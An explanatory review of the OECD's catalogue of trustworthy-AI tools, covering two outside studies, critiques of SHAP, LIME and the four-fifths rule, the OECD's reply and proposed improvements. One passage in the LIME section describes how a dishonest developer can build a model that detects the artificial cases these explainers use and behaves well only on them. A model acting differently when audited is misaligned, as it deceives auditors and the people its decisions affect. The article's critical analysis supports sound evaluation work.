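The OECD does not test the tools it lists, so any broader check has to come from outside. Two reviews come closest, though neither ran the tools to see whether they worked. Papademas and colleagues tallied the purposes of the 938 tools and 24 trust marks listed as of July 2025. Kaye and Dixon searched the Catalogue in 2023 for three measures that researchers dispute.

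### What the tools cover

Transparency was the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools were labelled for explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the rarest type, and most dealt with broad subjects such as privacy, fairness and human control. Procedural tools most often served transparency, fairness and privacy, objectives that suit checklists and documentation.

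Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers make tools for what is easiest to measure or most in demand. A program can calculate a gap in approval rates for almost any model, whereas defending a system against attack often takes work specific to that system. They also worry about the shortage of training, because staff who don't understand the ethical issues may fill in checklists mechanically. Both ideas are plausible, but the counts don't show whether either is correct.

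The paper also concludes that work on trustworthy AI in general neglects the areas that the Catalogue covers thinly. This conclusion is harder to support. The paper acknowledges that it used the OECD's labels without recoding any entries, and that its results depend on what the Catalogue includes.

The explainability gap may be partly a matter of labelling. A tool that shows why a model rejected a loan applicant could reasonably be labelled transparency, explainability or both, and ChatGPT chose some of the labels. Kaye and Dixon treated transparency, explainability and interpretability as one subject, and found that all but one of the 18 governance tools they studied closely addressed it. Recoding a sample of the "transparency" tools would show how many also explain decisions. Until then, a visitor looking for explainability tools would do better to search under both labels.

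Collection methods also affect the Catalogue's coverage. Most of its technical tools are popular GitHub projects, and training courses are unlikely to be on GitHub, so educational tools are less likely to be included. The AI Standards Hub doesn't supply general cybersecurity standards, which lowers the count for digital security.

The shortage of sustainability tools is more likely to be real. Respondents to the OECD's 2020 survey selected sustainable development less often than transparency or fairness, and Papademas and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 200 AI guidelines that also found little on the subject. However, the counts are more than a year old, and in June 2026 the OECD added AI Energy Score, a project to rate the energy efficiency of AI models.

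### What the trust marks cover

The 24 trust marks mainly covered testing a finished system or monitoring it in use. They rarely covered planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues call this an "audit culture" and argue that such checks come too late, since biased data is easier to fix before anyone builds a model on it. They recommend that marks also require work at the design stage, such as an assessment of a system's likely effects on people.

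The recommendation is sensible, but trust marks usually certify something finished, which explains part of this pattern. The sample is also small, so a single mark accounts for about four percentage points of any share.

The marks' most common target users were data scientists, developers and business leaders, with few aimed at policymakers. Papademas and colleagues infer that companies use the marks to police themselves. But the target-user labels record who is meant to use a scheme, not who awards the mark, so they cannot establish this. For example, an independent auditor could run a scheme whose target users are all developers.

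### The search for disputed measures

Kaye and Dixon examined whether published governance tools relied on methods that academic researchers had criticised. They focused on SHAP and LIME, which explain the outputs of AI models, and the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. They named 15 Catalogue entries that mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of these. Nine used Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, three used LIME, and three were fairness toolkits that drew on the four-fifths rule. Their summary gives a lower figure, "at least 12", which matches the number of SHAP and LIME entries alone.

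Press coverage gave more attention to a different number, with VentureBeat reporting that 38% of governance tools contained "faulty fixes". This refers to seven of 18 tools from governments and international organisations. The whole Catalogue counts as one of the seven, so the figure is not the share of Catalogue entries with a problem.

The test was also easy to fail, since a mention was enough. Singapore's financial regulator was among the seven, although one of its documents warned that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques might themselves introduce bias. The Catalogue lists Data Shapley, which the OECD says estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. Criticism of SHAP as a way to explain decisions therefore does not automatically apply to Data Shapley.

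### SHAP and LIME

SHAP measures how much each piece of information raised or lowered a model's prediction relative to the average, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations*. The method uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a game.

Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants an average approval score of 50, and gives one applicant 55. With only her income, the model would have given her 70, and with only her debts, 45. If income comes first, it adds 20 points and her debts then remove 15. If debts come first, they remove 5 points and her income then adds 10. SHAP averages the two orders:

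- Income: (20 + 10) / 2 = +15
- Debts: (−15 − 5) / 2 = −10

The scores add up to 5, the difference between her result and the average. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of inputs, so software often estimates the scores.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on choices the applicant never sees, such as which inputs an analyst counts as separate players. If the bank enters both monthly and annual income, the two may split the credit, and each will look less important than income really is. The scores are also easy to misread. The applicant's +15 for income does not mean that earning more would raise her score by any particular amount. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

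LIME also explains one decision at a time. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, it makes many slightly altered versions of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. For the loan applicant, it might vary her income and debts and find that debts mattered most near her own figures.

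LIME generates the altered versions at random, so running it twice on the same applicant can produce different explanations. The simple model may also fit badly if the bank's model behaves in a complicated way around her case. Both LIME and SHAP can also be manipulated. They test a model on artificial cases, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects those cases and behaves well only on them. Researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2020.

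A developer can still use the methods to find a suspicious input and then investigate it by other means. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers and practitioners disagree about how well the methods work, and the Alan Turing Institute suggests SHAP for auditing a loan approval model. The danger is greater when a bank gives a customer the scores as the full reason for refusing a loan. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers cited by Kaye and Dixon recommend a model simple enough to understand directly.

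### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that the process disadvantages the group with the lower rate.

If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, and the process fails. But the ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. The table compares three employers. Its last column gives the chance that an unbiased lottery picking the same total number of people would produce a gap at least as large in either direction.

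| Applicants in each group | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Result | Chance of such a gap in a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | Fails | About 53% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 0.75 | Fails | Almost zero |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 0.90 | Passes | About 0.01% |

The smallest employer fails the rule because of a gap that chance alone would produce more than half the time. Hiring one more woman would raise its ratio to 0.83, which passes. The last employer passes even though chance is very unlikely to explain its gap. The federal guidelines allow for both problems, since under them smaller differences can sometimes count as adverse impact and larger ones sometimes may not. In June 2023, the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law described the rule as only "a check" at the start of an investigation.

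Software that applies the four-fifths rule can easily omit the rule's qualifications. Kaye and Dixon found that parts of three toolkits in the Catalogue, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing, are based on its 80% threshold. The threshold has no particular authority outside American hiring. A hospital that used it to compare how often two groups of patients receive a treatment would also need to know how many in each group needed the treatment. A bank in another country might meet the threshold and still break that country's discrimination law.

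The choice of groups also affects the result. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in four groups, and approves 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women. Men and women then have the same overall approval rate, as do Black and white applicants. The bank would pass separate tests by sex and race with perfect ratios of 1, although Black women are approved at only two-thirds the rate of Black men.

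The toolkits still have some value despite the problem with one rule. The OECD's entry *IBM AI Fairness 360* describes a toolkit with more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 methods for reducing bias. Kaye and Dixon object to one of those methods, which alters data to reduce differences between groups. The entry presents the toolkit as suitable for finance, healthcare and education as well as personnel management, so users outside hiring need to know which parts to avoid.

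### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset of the OECD responded to the findings through the International Association of Privacy Professionals. According to Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Perset said that the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. The OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with tools. It also accepted feedback on specific tools and on ways to probe methods such as SHAP and LIME for weaknesses.

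Both critics belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Andrews reports that Dixon helped create the Catalogue. They praised the Catalogue's classification as a possible model for other collections. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the review had found "a lot of positive things going on", but that better evaluation was especially important for an organisation whose guidance governments follow. Dixon told VentureBeat that concentrated effort could meaningfully improve governance tools within six months.

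The disputed entries show little sign of change. AI Fairness 360 was still in the Catalogue in April 2025, and its entry for Aequitas was online that December. In February 2026, the entries for SHAP and LIME had a link for modifying them but no visible way to report a problem, though the OECD may have added a reporting system elsewhere.

Keeping the entries for SHAP and LIME is defensible, since many people use these methods and may want to read about them, but leaving out the known problems is harder to defend. The OECD entry for SHAP calls it "theoretically sound" and mentions none of the criticism, though whoever expanded the entry from a much shorter version could have added a warning. It also lists "feature independence" among SHAP's desirable properties, whereas the 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that popularised the method treats independence as an assumption that makes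 the scores easier to estimate. The LIME entry describes the method as a powerful way to help people understand and trust a model's decisions, especially in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and also gives no caution.

The format does allow warnings. The OECD page for one fairness checklist states that completing it "will not guarantee fairness".

The catalogue also contains simpler errors that could be found without any testing. The SHAP and LIME entries list identical figures for citations (18,717), GitHub stars (11,500) and forks (1,800). Two separate projects are very unlikely to match on all three, so at least one entry is probably wrong. The *mlr* entry has the name of a general machine-learning package, but its one-line description is of LIME.

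### Proposed additions

Kaye and Dixon proposed an expanded version of the OECD's 2021 framework. Their main additions would help a reader judge whether a tool suits a particular purpose and whether its maker's account of it is reliable.

| Proposed information | What it would tell a reader | Closest equivalent in the Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Where the tool is suitable, and where it is not | Target users and lifecycle stage |
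| Validity and reliability | Whether it measures what it should, and does so consistently | Results in the long description, where the submitter has them |
| Data policy | What happens to users' data, including whether the tool trains on it | No dedicated field |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for the tool and who profits from it | The submitter's relation to the tool |
| User reviews and ratings | What people thought after trying it | Use cases |

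Information about context of use would be the easiest to add. The OECD could add a sentence to the AI Fairness 360 page explaining that one of the toolkit's methods draws on an American hiring rule. It could also write one note about SHAP and attach it to every entry that uses the method.

Validity is more difficult, because someone has to do the testing. Kaye and Dixon recommend a cycle from the international quality standard ISO 9001:

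1. Plan: decide what the tool is for, and how well it must perform.
2. Do: test it on varied data, including deliberate attempts to make it fail.
3. Check: have outside experts review the test.
4. Act: publish the results, improve the tool and repeat.

A tester could check a bias detector by planting a known disparity in a dataset and seeing whether the tool finds it. Even at one working day per tool, testing 938 tools would take one person about four years, and many would change in the meantime. A more realistic plan might start with the most popular tools and those used for decisions about health, work or credit.

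Kaye and Dixon also recommend comparing what a tool measures with what a policy is meant to achieve. If a bank wants equally creditworthy people to have an equal chance of a loan, a reviewer could see without running any code that the four-fifths rule is a poor match, because it compares approval rates without considering creditworthiness.

### Evidence of use

It is also unclear how many people use the Catalogue to choose tools. Neither the OECD's FAQ nor its disclosures page gives visitor numbers, and neither outside review measured use or surveyed users. The star and citation counts on some entries measure the popularity of the tools themselves, most of which people can find without the Catalogue.

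Use cases are the most visible sign of activity in the Catalogue, but they may not come from people who found a tool there. For example, the OECD's *Nvidia* (2023), which describes the use of SHAP to explain credit risk, opens with the same text as *Nvidia*, the chip company's case study in the British government's portfolio. It is therefore evidence that Nvidia promoted an application of SHAP, but not that a bank discovered the method through the Catalogue. Several other entries, including the fairness checklist and mlr, had no use cases.

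The Catalogue's clearest documented use is as research material. Papademas and colleagues used it as a ready-made dataset, and Kaye and Dixon used it to trace how disputed methods spread. To find out whether it also helps practitioners, the OECD could publish how often visitors follow links to tools and later ask some visitors whether they adopted a tool.
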